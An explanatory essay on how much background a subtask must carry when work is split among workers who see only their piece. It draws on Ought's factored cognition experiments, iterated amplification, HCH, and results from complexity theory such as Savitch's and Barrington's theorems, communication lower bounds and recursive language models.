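# How much context a subtask must carry when workers see only their part of a problem

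## The problem: dividing work among people who cannot see the whole

Task decomposition means splitting a large problem into smaller ones that different people, or different runs of a computer program, can work on separately. In most workplaces, each worker also knows roughly what the whole is for. AI safety researchers have studied a stricter arrangement, in which each worker sees only one piece and whatever background someone chose to send with it. Reading that background uses up time or reading allowance that the worker could have spent on the piece itself. The size of problem that can be handled this way therefore depends on how much background each piece needs and whether that amount grows with the problem.

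Ought, a non-profit research group, ran most of the experiments with people on this subject. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a small case in which a person acting as judge has to say what a Pitchfork reviewer thought of an album. The judge may read at most 650 characters, a little over a hundred words, which is too few for the whole review. Two experts have read all of it and each offers an answer, but one of them is malicious and tries to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge can ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question, along with the experts' rival replies, goes to a different judge under the same limit, who may ask further questions. Neither expert can misquote the review, so the judges can rely on quotations but on nothing else the experts say.

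The *decomposer* is the person or model that splits a problem into subtasks and combines the answers. A *worker* does one subtask and sees only what comes with it. The judge in the album case is a worker limited to 650 characters, and also becomes a decomposer when asking a question. The *brief* is everything a worker receives with a subtask: the question, background, notes and instructions. The *budget* is the limit on one worker, measured in minutes, characters or, for language models, tokens (the word fragments such models process). *Context overhead* is the part of the budget a worker uses to take in the brief before starting the subtask. Ought's question about the album takes up 91 characters, about a seventh of the judge's budget, before the judge has seen either answer.

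Whether a subtask is limited by time or by length affects how people work. In its early experiments, Ought (2018) mostly gave participants 90 seconds per subtask. The time limit forced them to split problems up, but it also made them frantic, and Ought came to prefer a limit on text, for example 400 characters of input and 400 of output.

### Factored cognition and self-contained subtasks

Ought calls solving a thinking task by breaking it into small pieces for workers who have little context *factored cognition*. *Factored Cognition*, the project's main page, describes "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who don't know the big picture. As the word "mostly" implies, Ought assumed that the pieces could get by with little background, not that they would need none.

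Ideally, each piece of a problem is a *self-contained subtask*, which a worker can solve without knowing the larger problem it came from. In a physics problem, this might be an integral that someone can solve without knowing it has anything to do with physics. Many pieces are not self-contained. A series of essays on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Factored Cognition*, discusses the difference between a subproblem and a mere part of a large problem. Chapter 12 of a detective novel is only a part, while "Does the butler have an alibi for Tuesday evening?" is closer to a subproblem, although the person answering it still needs to know which Tuesday is meant.

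Workers can divide up the job of producing an answer or the job of judging one. In *factored generation*, they produce the answer themselves, such as a list of all the nouns in a sentence. In *factored evaluation*, they judge answers that somebody else has produced, for example by deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question about nouns. Ought moved from generation to evaluation in March 2019. One reason was that breaking down any interesting task by generation took enormous trees of work. Another was that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with Sudoku. It also seemed wasteful to recreate experts' ability from many small subtasks when they could already answer a question well.

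Even within one problem, some subtasks need more context than others. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* applies factored evaluation to a decision about laser eye surgery. One expert advises the surgery and another advises against it, and the person asking can't tell who is right. So the person asks which factors matter, and gets two lists that are also hard to compare. A narrower question is which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts. Anyone can answer that by reading the posts, without knowing anything about the patient. Further up, whoever weighs the factors against each other needs to know the patient's circumstances and preferences.

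Evaluation also changes who writes the brief. In the album game, the experts have read everything and can choose what a judge needs, although one of them has an incentive to choose badly. In factored generation, the decomposer is often a worker too, and must write briefs for others with a small budget and a partial view of the problem.

Subtasks can also be arranged as a tree or a relay. In a *tree*, a decomposer sends out subtasks, workers may split them again, and the answers go back to whoever asked. Ought built a web app called Mosaic for this. In a *relay*, each worker continues from the previous worker's notes and partial work. In Ought's relay experiment, each programmer had ten minutes. In a tree, someone must write a new brief for every subtask and can tailor it to that subtask. In a relay, the brief is the accumulated notes and work, so it tends to get longer unless a worker spends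 part of a turn tidying it.

Some tree systems, including Mosaic, also have *pointers*. A pointer is a short label that stands for a longer text. A worker can pass it on without reading the text, or open it, which uses resources. With pointers, a question about why a character in a novel crashed a car can include the whole novel and still take up one line. The brief looks short, but its context overhead is the amount of text the worker has to open.

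### Why AI safety researchers care

Developers can train a machine-learning system well when they can tell good output from bad. Anyone can count the territory at the end of a game of Go, but much of the work in designing a great board game or advising on a medical decision is figuring out what a good answer would be. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that training on an easier stand-in for the real goal can produce poor or misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that does not serve what people wanted. Human demonstrations and judgments don't help once the task is too complicated for people to evaluate. Short tasks are easier to specify and check. The 2022 tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents this as a contrast between supervising each step of a system's reasoning and supervising only the final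 result. Supervising each step requires breaking the reasoning into steps that people can follow.

Iterated amplification is the best-known plan for getting from short tasks to hard ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines its central step, Amp(M), as the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. Training then teaches M to imitate Amp(M), and the cycle repeats. Suppose M can at first answer only questions that a person could answer in 15 minutes. A human with access to M splits a harder question into pieces of that size, sends them to M and combines the replies. M then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, each piece can be as hard as a whole question was in the previous round.

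HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised limit of dividing work this way. A person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine to consult. This is equivalent to a tree of copies of one person, each seeing only the question sent by the copy above. Ought describes a finite version in which you have 15 minutes and 100 fast assistants who are copies of you, each with 15 minutes and 100 assistants of their own. Nobody in the tree thinks for longer than 15 minutes, but the second layer alone has 10,000 people with 2,500 hours between them, more than a year of full-time work.

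The hope behind both schemes is that many workers with little context can together match one thinker who works for a long time. Ought treated this as an open question. If each of those 10,000 people needs 14 minutes to understand the problem, under 170 of the 2,500 hours are left for solving it. The safety case also weakens, because a step that makes sense only to someone who understands the whole problem is no longer a short task that an outsider can check. And if divided work performed much worse than a model trained directly on results, a developer would have a commercial reason to drop the division, however much safer it was.

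### Length, selection and return

When a subtask goes wrong "for lack of context", the brief may have needed to be longer than the budget allowed, the decomposer may not have known what to put in it, or the answer may have lost information on the way back. People often treat these as one problem, but they have different remedies.

An experiment by Ought (2020) with film reviews has a good example of the problem of length. Experts who had read a review tried to refute false claims about it for judges who had not, and they could use only short quotations. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and the review mentioned that one of them had finished college. Ought writes the general pattern with S for the claim, q for the quotation and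 t for the full text:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who sees only the quotation finds the claim more likely than not, while one who reads the whole review finds it almost certainly false. Ought's experts struggled to find a 200-character quotation that would close this gap. For some claims, a 300-character quotation would have been enough. For others, the evidence was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. An expert could still state within 200 characters that the activists are adults and that one is a college graduate, but the judge would have to take the expert's word for it. The length a brief needs therefore depends partly on whether the worker can trust it or has to be able to verify it.

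In the film case the expert knew exactly what the judge was missing, but whoever divides up the work often doesn't know what the worker is missing. In the eye surgery example, the patient might box at weekends. An eye surgeon would want to know that, and it takes only three words to say, but a patient writing the brief may not realize that it matters. Allowing a longer brief is a poor remedy, because the patient would fill the extra space with other things. Letting the worker ask questions might help, provided the worker can tell that something is missing.

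Information is also lost when workers report their answers. One review in Ought's data has a paragraph about a character called Ruth, who puts up with one small humiliation after another until she snaps. No single sentence reveals much about the quality of the film, yet the paragraph as a whole is positive. A worker who has read it can send back "favourable". If a second worker, with a different paragraph, sends back "unfavourable", the decomposer cannot tell how much weight to give each answer. Longer answers would help, but they add to what the decomposer must read, and that is limited too. A judge with a 650-character limit who asks all six questions has about 108 characters for each answer, even if nothing else counts against the limit.

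### How the overhead might grow

How fast the overhead grows with the problem matters more than its size on any one problem. Suppose each worker has B minutes and needs c of them to read the brief. A problem containing W minutes of actual work then needs at least W / (B − c) workers, ignoring the effort of splitting the problem and combining the results. If there are 600 minutes of work and each worker has ten minutes, a two-minute brief requires 75 workers, a five-minute brief requires 120, and a nine-minute brief requires 600. With a ten-minute brief, no number of workers is enough, because reading it takes all the time each worker has.

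Whether this method works therefore depends on how c changes as the problem gets larger. It might stay bounded, so that a worker on a vast problem needs no more background than a worker on a modest one. It might grow slowly: if every doubling of the problem added ten seconds to the brief, a problem a thousand times as large would add only about a hundred seconds. Or the brief might grow in proportion to the problem, until each piece needs nearly the whole. A one-minute brief would then become a ten-minute brief on a problem ten times as large, and workers with ten minutes each would have no time left to do the task, however many workers there were.

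In early work at Ought, reading-comprehension questions that took one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when participants divided them up, a slowdown of at least six times. This slowdown includes all the overhead of dividing the work, not just the time spent reading briefs, and the problems were all roughly the same size. Finding out how the overhead changes with problem size requires varying the size or proving a result that holds for all sizes.

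## What computer science proves about how small a brief can be

The harm from a growing brief depends on how people arrange the work. The formula W / (B − c) gives the number of workers needed for W minutes of work when each spends c of their B minutes on the brief. It assumes that every brief is equally long. The following calculations use invented numbers to illustrate what happens when briefs get longer as the work goes on.

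Suppose the workers form a relay with ten-minute turns. The first worker reads for two minutes, and each later worker reads for half a minute more than the one before. The useful part of a turn shrinks from 8 minutes to 7.5, then to 7, and so on down to half a minute for the sixteenth worker. The seventeenth spends the whole turn reading. Those sixteen turns contain 68 minutes of useful work, and nobody who joins later can add to it. The relay can finish an hour-long job, in eleven turns, but it can never finish a 70-minute job. If the overhead starts at c₀ and grows by g minutes per turn, the ceiling on useful work is

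(B − c₀)² / 2g + (B − c₀) / 2

Doubling the budget to twenty minutes would raise the ceiling from 68 minutes to 333. Tidier notes that grow by only a quarter of a minute per turn would raise it to 132, but neither change would remove it.

In a tree, the same growth does much less harm. Say every worker sends out two subtasks, and the brief again starts at two minutes but grows by half a minute with each level of the tree. There is again room for sixteen levels, but sixteen levels hold 65,535 workers, who between them do over a thousand hours of useful work. (This leaves out the time they need to write briefs and read answers.)

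Computer scientists have proved results about what makes a brief grow when the workers are machines, measuring its size in bits of memory or communication instead of minutes. For some problems, a brief of nearly constant size is enough for a computation of any length, but for others the brief must grow in proportion to the input, no matter how clever the workers are.

### Savitch's recursion: small briefs for a long computation

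Take any process that moves step by step from one state to another. A state here is a complete description of the situation, such as the arrangement of a sliding puzzle or the contents of a computer's memory. Can the process get from state a to state b in exactly 2^k steps? In 1970 Walter Savitch, then a graduate student, published a way to answer this with very little memory. In terms of workers and subtasks, it goes like this:

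1. If k is 0, check whether a single permitted move leads from a to b, and report yes or no.
2. Otherwise, pick some state m that might be the halfway point.
3. Ask one worker whether a can reach m in 2^(k−1) steps. If so, ask another whether m can reach b in 2^(k−1) steps.
4. If both say yes, report yes. If not, go back and try another m. When there are none left to try, report no.

Every worker follows the same four instructions, and every brief consists of two states and a counter. Suppose a state takes 1,000 bits and the computation runs for about a million steps, so the counter k starts at 20. Every brief, from the top of the tree to the bottom twenty levels down, is then roughly 2,000 bits long. No worker needs the full record of the computation, which would take about a billion bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds one level to the tree and almost nothing to each brief.

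The total memory is small too. The lecture notes *14.3. Nondeterministic Space and Savitch's Theorem* explain that workers on the same level can take turns with the same scratch paper. At any moment, then, each level has only one open subtask with one candidate midpoint, which comes to about 20,000 bits in the example. Savitch's theorem generalizes this result. If a machine that can make lucky guesses solves a problem with s bits of memory, a machine that cannot guess needs at most on the order of s² bits. Lipton (2009), in *Savitch's Theorem*, called it an embarrassment that in almost forty years nobody had improved on the square or proved it necessary.

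The difficulty is in step 2, where Savitch's method may have to try every one of the 2^1000 possible states, a number with 302 digits, as a midpoint, and do so again at each level. If someone supplied the right midpoint every time, the workers would only have to check about a million single moves, no more than the length of the computation itself. Keeping the brief short therefore creates extra work for the decomposer when it chooses where to split.

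It also matters that a state is complete, meaning that it includes everything that affects what can happen next. In a sliding puzzle, the arrangement of the tiles is a complete state, so a worker who knows two arrangements doesn't need the history. Halfway through a legal opinion, a complete state would include the draft, the documents, what the client said on the phone and why the lawyer dropped an earlier line of argument. A brief containing two such states could be longer than the original problem.

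### Equality and Disjointness: when a summary is too short

For other problems no short summary is enough, and the proofs of this come from communication complexity, a field that Andrew Yao started in 1979. Two people, by convention Alice and Bob, each hold part of the input and want to answer a question about the whole. They agree on a method beforehand and can do unlimited computation, and only the bits they send each other are counted. For divided work, this gives a minimum for how much two workers, or two groups of workers, must exchange through briefs and answers, however capable they are.

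The simplest example is *Equality*. Alice and Bob each have a copy of a contract, n bits long, and want to know whether the copies are identical. Without randomness they need n bits, so Alice might as well send Bob the whole contract. If they could always manage with fewer than n bits, there would be fewer than 2^n possible conversations but 2^n possible contracts. Alice and Bob would therefore have the same conversation when both hold some contract x as when both hold a different contract y. Now suppose Alice holds x and Bob holds y. Alice sends what she would send if both held x, and Bob sends what he would send if both held y. Since those conversations are identical, they wrongly conclude that the copies match. Computer scientists call a collection of inputs like these matching pairs a *fooling set*.

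Alice and Bob can send far fewer bits if they accept a small risk of error. Suppose both can see the same list of n random bits. Alice counts the 1s in her contract at the positions where the random list has a 1, and tells Bob whether the count is odd or even. Bob makes the same count on his copy. The results always agree if the contracts are identical, and disagree half the time if they differ in even a single bit. After twenty rounds with fresh random lists, the chance of missing a difference is below one in a million. If Alice and Bob don't already share a random list, they need to send about log n more bits to agree on one. For a contract of a million bits, the message shrinks from a million bits to a few dozen.

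*Set Disjointness* requires much more communication than Equality. Alice and Bob each have a calendar with n slots, and they want to know whether any slot is free for both. Even if they use randomness and accept a small chance of error, they must exchange at least some fixed fraction of n bits. Alexander Razborov proved this using cases where they share either no free slots or exactly one. Roughly, the difference is that in Equality, any change to a contract has an even chance of altering Alice's odd-or-even count, whatever Bob holds. With calendars, a free slot matters only if Bob is free at the same time, and Alice doesn't know when that is, so she can't tell which of her thousands of free slots to leave out of the summary.

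### How large the notes in a relay must be

The same bound applies to a relay of workers who read the input in order. Suppose the early workers read Alice's calendar, the later ones read Bob's, and each can pass on at most S bits of notes. The later workers learn about Alice's calendar only from the notes handed over at the midpoint. Alice and Bob could therefore imitate the relay, with Alice doing the early workers' part and sending Bob the notes, and Bob doing the rest. This would solve Disjointness with S bits of communication, so S must be at least of order n.

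The relay could also go back to the beginning and read everything again. With p passes, the notes cross the middle 2p − 1 times, in one direction or the other, so S × (2p − 1) has to be of order n. Put more simply:

size of notes × number of passes ≥ order n

If the calendars have a million slots each, a relay with one pass can't do much better than copying out Alice's whole calendar, which is half of the total input. With a hundred passes, the notes could shrink to about 5,000 bits, ignoring the constant factor. The time the workers save by reading shorter notes goes to rereading the calendars.

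In this case, the brief must grow in proportion to the problem. If the relay makes one pass and the calendars double in length, the notes must double too. A tree has the same problem if one worker reads Alice's calendar and another reads Bob's. The questions and answers that pass through the decomposer must total order n bits, regardless of the number of rounds.

The notes had to be long because the split gave matching entries to different workers. Suppose instead that the first worker sees Monday at 9:00 in both calendars, the next sees Monday at 9:30 in both, and so on. Each worker then reads two bits and passes on a one-bit note saying whether anyone has found a common slot yet, however long the calendars are.

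Whoever makes the split therefore needs to know which entries belong together. This is obvious with calendars, but in a long contract, clause 4 may contradict clause 212, and a decomposer who hasn't read both has no reason to send them to the same worker. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for good places to split an AI agent's run by graphing which of its steps depend on which.

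### Barrington's theorem: notes with five possible values

Relays with tiny notes and an enormous number of turns are at the other end of the trade-off. In *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, Barrington (1986) imagines a chimpanzee looking at a row of black and white squares through a window that shows one square at a time. Its only memory is a single symbol from a small vocabulary. It follows a long tape of prewritten instructions, such as to move the window left, or to replace one symbol with another if the square is black. Can it find out whether most of the squares are black?

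The chimpanzee can't count, and one symbol isn't enough to store a running total. Hansen and Jensen (2010), in *Lecture 16*, remark that the task seems to need a counter of about log n bits, or 20 bits for a million squares. Allan Borodin and three colleagues conjectured in 1983 that with any fixed vocabulary the tape must be impractically long. Barrington disproved this with a vocabulary of five symbols.

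In a small example of the method, four workers want to find out whether two statements, A and B, are both true. Their notes are a single number from 1 to 5, which starts at 1.

- Worker 1 checks A. If it is true, this worker moves the number one place along the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1.
- Worker 2 checks B. If it is true, this worker moves the number one place along a different cycle, 1→3→5→4→2→1.
- Worker 3 checks A again and, if it is true, moves the number one place *backwards* along worker 1's cycle.
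- Worker 4 checks B again and, if it is true, moves the number one place backwards along worker 2's cycle.

| True statements | After worker 1 | After worker 2 | After worker 3 | After worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| only A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| only B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only one statement is true, the two moves that depend on it cancel out. If both are true, the moves don't cancel, because their order matters, and the number ends at 3. After worker 2, the number can be 1 whether both statements are true or neither is, but the last worker always gets the right answer.

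Together, the four workers either leave every number in place or move each one a step along a new cycle, 1→3→2→5→4→1. A single worker does the same kind of thing, so A and B can be the results of longer chains. Each "and" then takes four shorter chains, one after another. "Not" needs no extra workers, and any logical circuit (a network of gates that each combine one or two true-or-false values) can consist of only "and" and "not". Barrington shows that a circuit with d layers becomes a relay of at most 4^d workers.

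When d grows only with the logarithm of the input size, the length of the relay is a fixed power of n. This covers a large class of functions, including multiplication of whole numbers and every question that depends only on how many inputs are true. But the relay can still be very long. A circuit with 20 layers can take in about a million inputs, and its relay may need a trillion turns, about a million for each input. The proof also requires five values, and Rao (2022) says in *Lecture 2* that the result is not known to hold with four.

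This is consistent with the bound for calendars, which sets a minimum for the size of the notes multiplied by the number of passes. A number from 1 to 5 carries about 2.3 bits. A relay with notes that small can still settle Disjointness if it goes back and forth between the calendars a number of times proportional to n, and Barrington's relay makes more than enough passes.

Besides the notes, each worker needs an instruction that names one input and two ways of changing the number, one for each value the input might have. With a million inputs, the notes and the instruction together fit in about 36 bits. The knowledge of how to solve the problem is in the plan, because someone must first have a circuit, which is a complete method for solving it, before it can be translated mechanically into a list of instructions. Barrington describes the result as "a long program and a very limited machine".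 Similarly, people who know the law write a tax form, and someone who doesn't can fill in line 14 by subtracting line 13 from line 12, but nobody who sees only that line will notice if the form is wrong.

### Recursion and the context window of a language model

A language model has a limit of this sort, its context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that can call itself. The model writes out a subtask, and a fresh run of the same model sees only that subtask and returns only the answer. The fresh run can make further calls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats this scheme as one of many possible rules for selecting which part of everything written so far a model sees next. Other rules include retrieving old passages and compressing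 the text.

Yang and his co-authors prove that a recursive model can carry out any computation of T steps while each run sees only the original input and a number of extra tokens proportional to log T. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the extra part. In one of their proofs, the model simulates an ordinary step-by-step computer, and each subtask is to find what the computer's memory holds at a given position and step. That depends only on what a few positions held one step earlier, so the worker can get those values through further subtasks and work out the answer.

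They also compare recursion with other ways of managing a context of size S, where S is at least the length of the input and constant factors don't count:

| Arrangement | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| One running text, nothing thrown away | Everything that takes S steps, and nothing that needs more than about S² |
| One running text with periodic summaries | Anything whose working memory fits in S |
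| Subtasks nested to a fixed depth | The same as with summaries |
| Subtasks nested to any depth | Anything that takes up to an exponential number of steps in S |

No method that works in one running text can do better than summaries, however it chooses what to keep. Delegation with a fixed number of levels is no better than summaries. The gain comes from letting subtasks create their own subtasks without limit. Adding tools and several specialised agents brings no further gain of this kind, as long as each run has the same context limit and the tools don't do the hard computing themselves.

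In the proof, every run can see the whole input, so the theorem limits only how much has to be added to the problem statement. It doesn't show that workers can do without the problem statement itself. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that recursion doesn't shorten the input a call has to read, and that if the answer is a detail hidden in a long document, recursion helps only once the model has found the right passage.

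The number of subtasks is another difficulty. Going back one step at a time can require as many levels of nested subtasks as the computation has steps. If each question about the memory leads to three more about the step before, there are 59,049 questions ten steps back, most of them repeats. A shared record of earlier answers would avoid the repetition, but the basic model doesn't have one.

Their experiments include one problem where the subtasks needed the whole input and one where they didn't. The first was a logic puzzle, deciding whether a list of variables can each be set to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. The researchers trained a small model to try one variable at a time and pass the rest of the problem to a fresh run. They put the original puzzle at the top of every subtask so that each run had the overall goal. The model got 64% right on puzzles harder than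 any in its training, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o, without special training, got 49%. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of recursion from the effect of training.

The second problem was the game of Go on a four-by-four board. The researchers trained three copies of the same small model on the same games, so the comparison is fairer. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the recursive version reproduced the entire search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a version that kept everything in one text and 5.6% for one that could erase and summarise. As in Savitch's recursion, the state was small and complete, because each subtask consisted of a board position and needed nothing from the positions before it.

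### From bits to people

These theorems measure briefs in bits, and a brief that is short in bits can still be useless to a person. The 2,000 bits in the Savitch example would fit in 250 characters of plain text, well under the 650-character limit that Ought set for its judges. A computer could start work on them at once, but a person would have no idea what to do with 250 characters describing two states of a computer's memory. By contrast, "he boxes at weekends" tells an eye surgeon a lot in 20 characters, because the surgeon already knows what a punch can do to an eye after surgery.

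Communication complexity doesn't count the bits needed to explain the question or the method, because it assumes that Alice and Bob understand both perfectly from the start. For human workers, that explanation may take up most of the brief, so we can infer little about how many minutes a person would need from a proof that a small number of bits is enough. Lower bounds apply better to people, because if no method can settle a question with fewer than a million bits of notes, people can't either. But these bounds are about methods that must work for every possible input, or for especially awkward ones, and real inputs are more limited. Calendars follow working hours, and a judge of film reviews only has to handle reviews that somebody might write.

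The results also depend on what the decomposer can see. Someone who has read everything can put matching calendar entries together, name the midpoint of a computation or write out Barrington's instructions. A decomposer with the same small budget as the workers has to find the split, which may be as hard as solving the original problem. In HCH, the idealised tree of copies of one person, even the copy at the top has only a short time to think, so no copy has the full view of the problem that Barrington's planner has.

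In factored evaluation, the experts are in that position, although one of them may be lying. With Savitch's question, the lie does little harm. Suppose one expert claims that a leads to b in a million steps, and a second expert denies it. The judge asks the first expert for the midpoint and asks the second which half is wrong. If the claim is false, at least one half must be false, whatever midpoint the first expert names, and an honest opponent can point to it. If the claim is true and the first expert is honest, both halves are true, so a dishonest opponent has no false half to point to. After twenty rounds, the dispute is about a single step, which the judge can check without having seen any of the others. But the judge must be able to rely on each midpoint being a complete state. The sentence "by the middle of the novel, Ruth has lost patience" is not a complete state, because the second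 half of the book may depend on something it leaves out.

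## Can many small workers hold an understanding that none of them has?

The theorems about short briefs all assume that somebody already has a method. For some problems, finding the method takes long study, and people who haven't done that study don't know how to split the work. The usual example is a hard textbook exercise. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, asks whether you could solve one in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material and have only 15 minutes each with the book. Most of the arguments about this are thought experiments.

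*Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduced the LessWrong essays that distinguish a subproblem from a part of a problem. One of his examples is a linear algebra textbook exercise, which is to prove that no operator T on seven-dimensional space makes T² + T + I nilpotent. An operator here is a certain kind of rule for turning one list of seven numbers into another, and I is the operator that changes nothing. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every list into zeros.

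Because seven is odd, a theorem in the book guarantees a list v, not all zeros, that T multiplies by a real number λ. So T² + T + I multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1, which equals (λ + ½)² + ¾ and is always positive. Applying this operator repeatedly therefore never turns v into zero.

Checking that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾ is a self-contained subtask with a one-line brief, and anyone who remembers school algebra can do it without knowing what an operator is. But nobody would think of assigning it before deciding to look for v, and someone who has read only the exercise has no reason to look for v. The number seven is also a distraction, since all that matters is that it is odd. Harth considers this exercise relatively easy, so the difficulty would be greater with the hardest one in the book.

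### Pointers: working with a book nobody has read

No worker can read the textbook in 15 minutes, but a worker can receive a pointer to it. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains how workers can use pointers to handle large texts. Suppose a worker gets the question "Do contracts #1 and #2 require the same notice?", where #1 and #2 are pointers to forty-page documents.

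1. The worker asks which paragraph of #1 sets the notice period, and gets back a new pointer, #3.
2. The worker asks the same about #2 and gets back #4.
3. The worker opens #3 and reads that either side must give three months' notice.
4. The worker asks whether #4 also requires three months. Somebody else opens #4 and replies that it requires one.
5. The worker reports that the contracts differ.

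This worker has read one paragraph out of eighty pages. Other workers found the relevant paragraphs, perhaps by reading the contracts one passage at a time. In Ought's example, a book is a chain of passages, each ending with a pointer to the rest, so no worker has to read more than one passage.

Suppose a schedule at the back of #2 extends the notice period for large orders. Any of the workers could have opened it, but nothing in #4 suggests doing so. Someone who had read the whole contract might remember the schedule on reaching the paragraph about notice. A pointer is useful only to a worker who has a question about what it points to. Every worker can look up the textbook's theorem about odd dimensions, along with hundreds of other theorems. A worker who guessed that the seven mattered could ask which theorems mention odd dimensions and would find it, but someone would still have to work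 out how to use it.

Ought also suggests giving a worker a pointer to the larger computation the subtask came from. A worker asked for the size of a football field could then find out which unit would be most useful. This shortens the brief because the decomposer no longer has to predict what the worker will need, but the worker has to notice that something is missing. Ought notes that this may be circular, since making sense of a large tree of work when each worker sees only a small part of it may be hard for the same reasons the original problem was hard.

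### Affable: two examples that automated everything after them

If a worker decides what to do without opening a pointer, the same decision will be right whatever the pointer contains. For example, to answer "What is the length of list #1?", a worker asks whether the list is empty. If so, the answer is 0. If not, the worker asks for the length of the list without its first item and adds 1. Once a program has recorded what people do in these two cases, it can find the length of any list without them.

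In 2018, Ought built a prototype called Affable that reused recorded decisions in this way. Derek Elkins, its developer, tested it on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function, including numbers. In this language, λx.x returns whatever you give it, and λx.λy.x takes two things and returns the first. Elkins worked through two small expressions by answering questions:

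(λx.x)(λy.y)

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)

Their values are λy.y and λw.w. He found them by following the CEK machine, an established procedure for evaluating such expressions in small steps. After those two examples, Affable could evaluate every other expression in the language without more human answers, including exponentiation and expressions that run forever. Elkins confirmed this by reading the recorded decisions as program code. Two examples were enough, presumably because together they involve every kind of step in the procedure.

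Programmers can translate any computer program into the lambda calculus, so any computation can be split into steps small enough for a worker who sees only a few labels. Ought reaches the same conclusion with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one square of a tape at a time. Each worker carries out one step and needs to see only the current square, so the brief stays short however long the computation gets, as in Savitch's recursion.

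But Elkins already knew the procedure he was showing the system how to carry out, while the workers who get the textbook exercise have no procedure. They could use brute force, writing out every possible string of symbols and checking whether each one is a valid proof. If the shortest proof has 200 symbols from an alphabet of 50, there are about 10³⁴⁰ strings of that length. Affable is therefore good evidence that anything a computer can do can be broken into small steps, but it is no evidence that people could find those steps for an open-ended question. In the same update, Ought wrote that its experiments with people had probably not yet reached "the hard core of factored cognition" either.

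### Harth's comparison: one hour against a hundred years

Harth compares the worker at the top of an HCH tree in which everyone has an hour with a single person who thinks for a hundred years. Many people would expect the single person to solve extremely hard problems but are less sure about the worker in the tree. Harth wants to know what the difference is.

Harth begins with how people think. The brain solves some problems in a single step, such as 10 × 17. When a problem is slightly too hard for that, such as 12 × 17, the brain produces an easier problem, solves it, and then produces another. When choosing a present for a friend, you similarly ask yourself what her hobbies are, and then perhaps what she has complained about lately. Harth concludes that understanding a problem is itself a matter of breaking it down. The hundred-year thinker uses decomposition all the time, so decomposition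 can't be what puts the tree at a disadvantage. The thinker and the worker at the top of the tree also both come up with one subproblem at a time, so they don't differ in that respect.

Two differences remain. The top worker can switch between asking and solving only as many times as an hour allows. And the workers can communicate only through text, whereas the lone thinker keeps what she has learned in her head.

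The limit on switching matters because good questions depend on earlier answers. A chess player may have to study several lines before realizing that the opponent's bishop is the real trouble, and only then can she ask how to deal with it. In Harth's simple model, each answer increases the asker's understanding by a fixed fraction c of what it already is. Starting from 1, understanding after t questions is

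(1 + c)^t

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the top worker asks 60 questions in her hour and each answer increases her understanding by 10%. She ends with about 300 times her initial understanding. The lone thinker spends ten seconds answering each of her own questions and gains only a thousandth as much from each one. She still catches up after about 57,000 questions, which take 159 hours, or four working weeks. She can then keep going, while the top worker's hour is over. These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because the model gives the thinker a score with more than 3,000 digits after a hundred working years, and Harth himself says that real progress comes in jumps.

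The model implies a limit on how hard a problem the tree can solve. Up to that limit, a worker can return a perfect answer as long as the workers below her do. Beyond it, even perfect answers to the questions she can think of won't give her the understanding she needs within an hour. Harth thinks finding the perfect questions is about as hard as solving the problem, so if she asked the tree which questions to ask, the workers below would reach the same limit. When he is stuck on a problem himself, he finds that he lacks a new angle on it. He suspects that working out how to split a problem may be most of the work of solving it.

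This ceiling exists because each worker starts close to 1, so how firm it is depends on how much understanding a brief can convey. If the top worker's notes could give the next person half of what she had understood, that person would start at about 150 and finish the hour at about 46,000, and the one after would get further still. Harth thinks briefs convey understanding poorly. Late in the process, the question "What is the best way to think about this?" has to include "given everything I've found out so far", and writing all that out is difficult. A skill that takes hundreds of examples to learn won't fit in the notes at all. Some of what a worker learned may also matter more to the whole problem than the answer she sends back, and nobody above her will hear of it.

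In Christiano's stronger version of HCH, workers can go back to the same assistants and pass on pointers to those assistants. Harth expects this to help with missing context but not much with the other problems. Real people can't save their state of mind and return to it later, so Ought suggests letting different people answer follow-up questions from the notes. The notes must then again contain everything important.

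By the end of the series, Harth thought there was an 85% chance that Ought would *not* demonstrate something like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook using people new to the material who each work for at most 30 minutes. Before writing the series, he would have said 50 to 60%. He was much more hopeful about debate, a form of factored evaluation, because the debaters already understand the problem and choose how to split it. A judge of the nilpotent proof has to check only the one claim the debaters disagree about, which might be the line of school algebra.

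### Tacit knowledge and very short briefs

How much a worker loses by seeing only a piece depends on the size of the piece. Saunders distinguishes two versions of Christiano's scheme that people had tended to mix up. With *high-bandwidth oversight*, a worker has between 15 minutes and a day and can look at as much as that time allows. With *low-bandwidth oversight*, the worker may receive only briefs from a fixed, finite set. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible briefs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders translates these sizes into about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English, so a worker limited to the smaller size couldn't read the whole textbook exercise at once.

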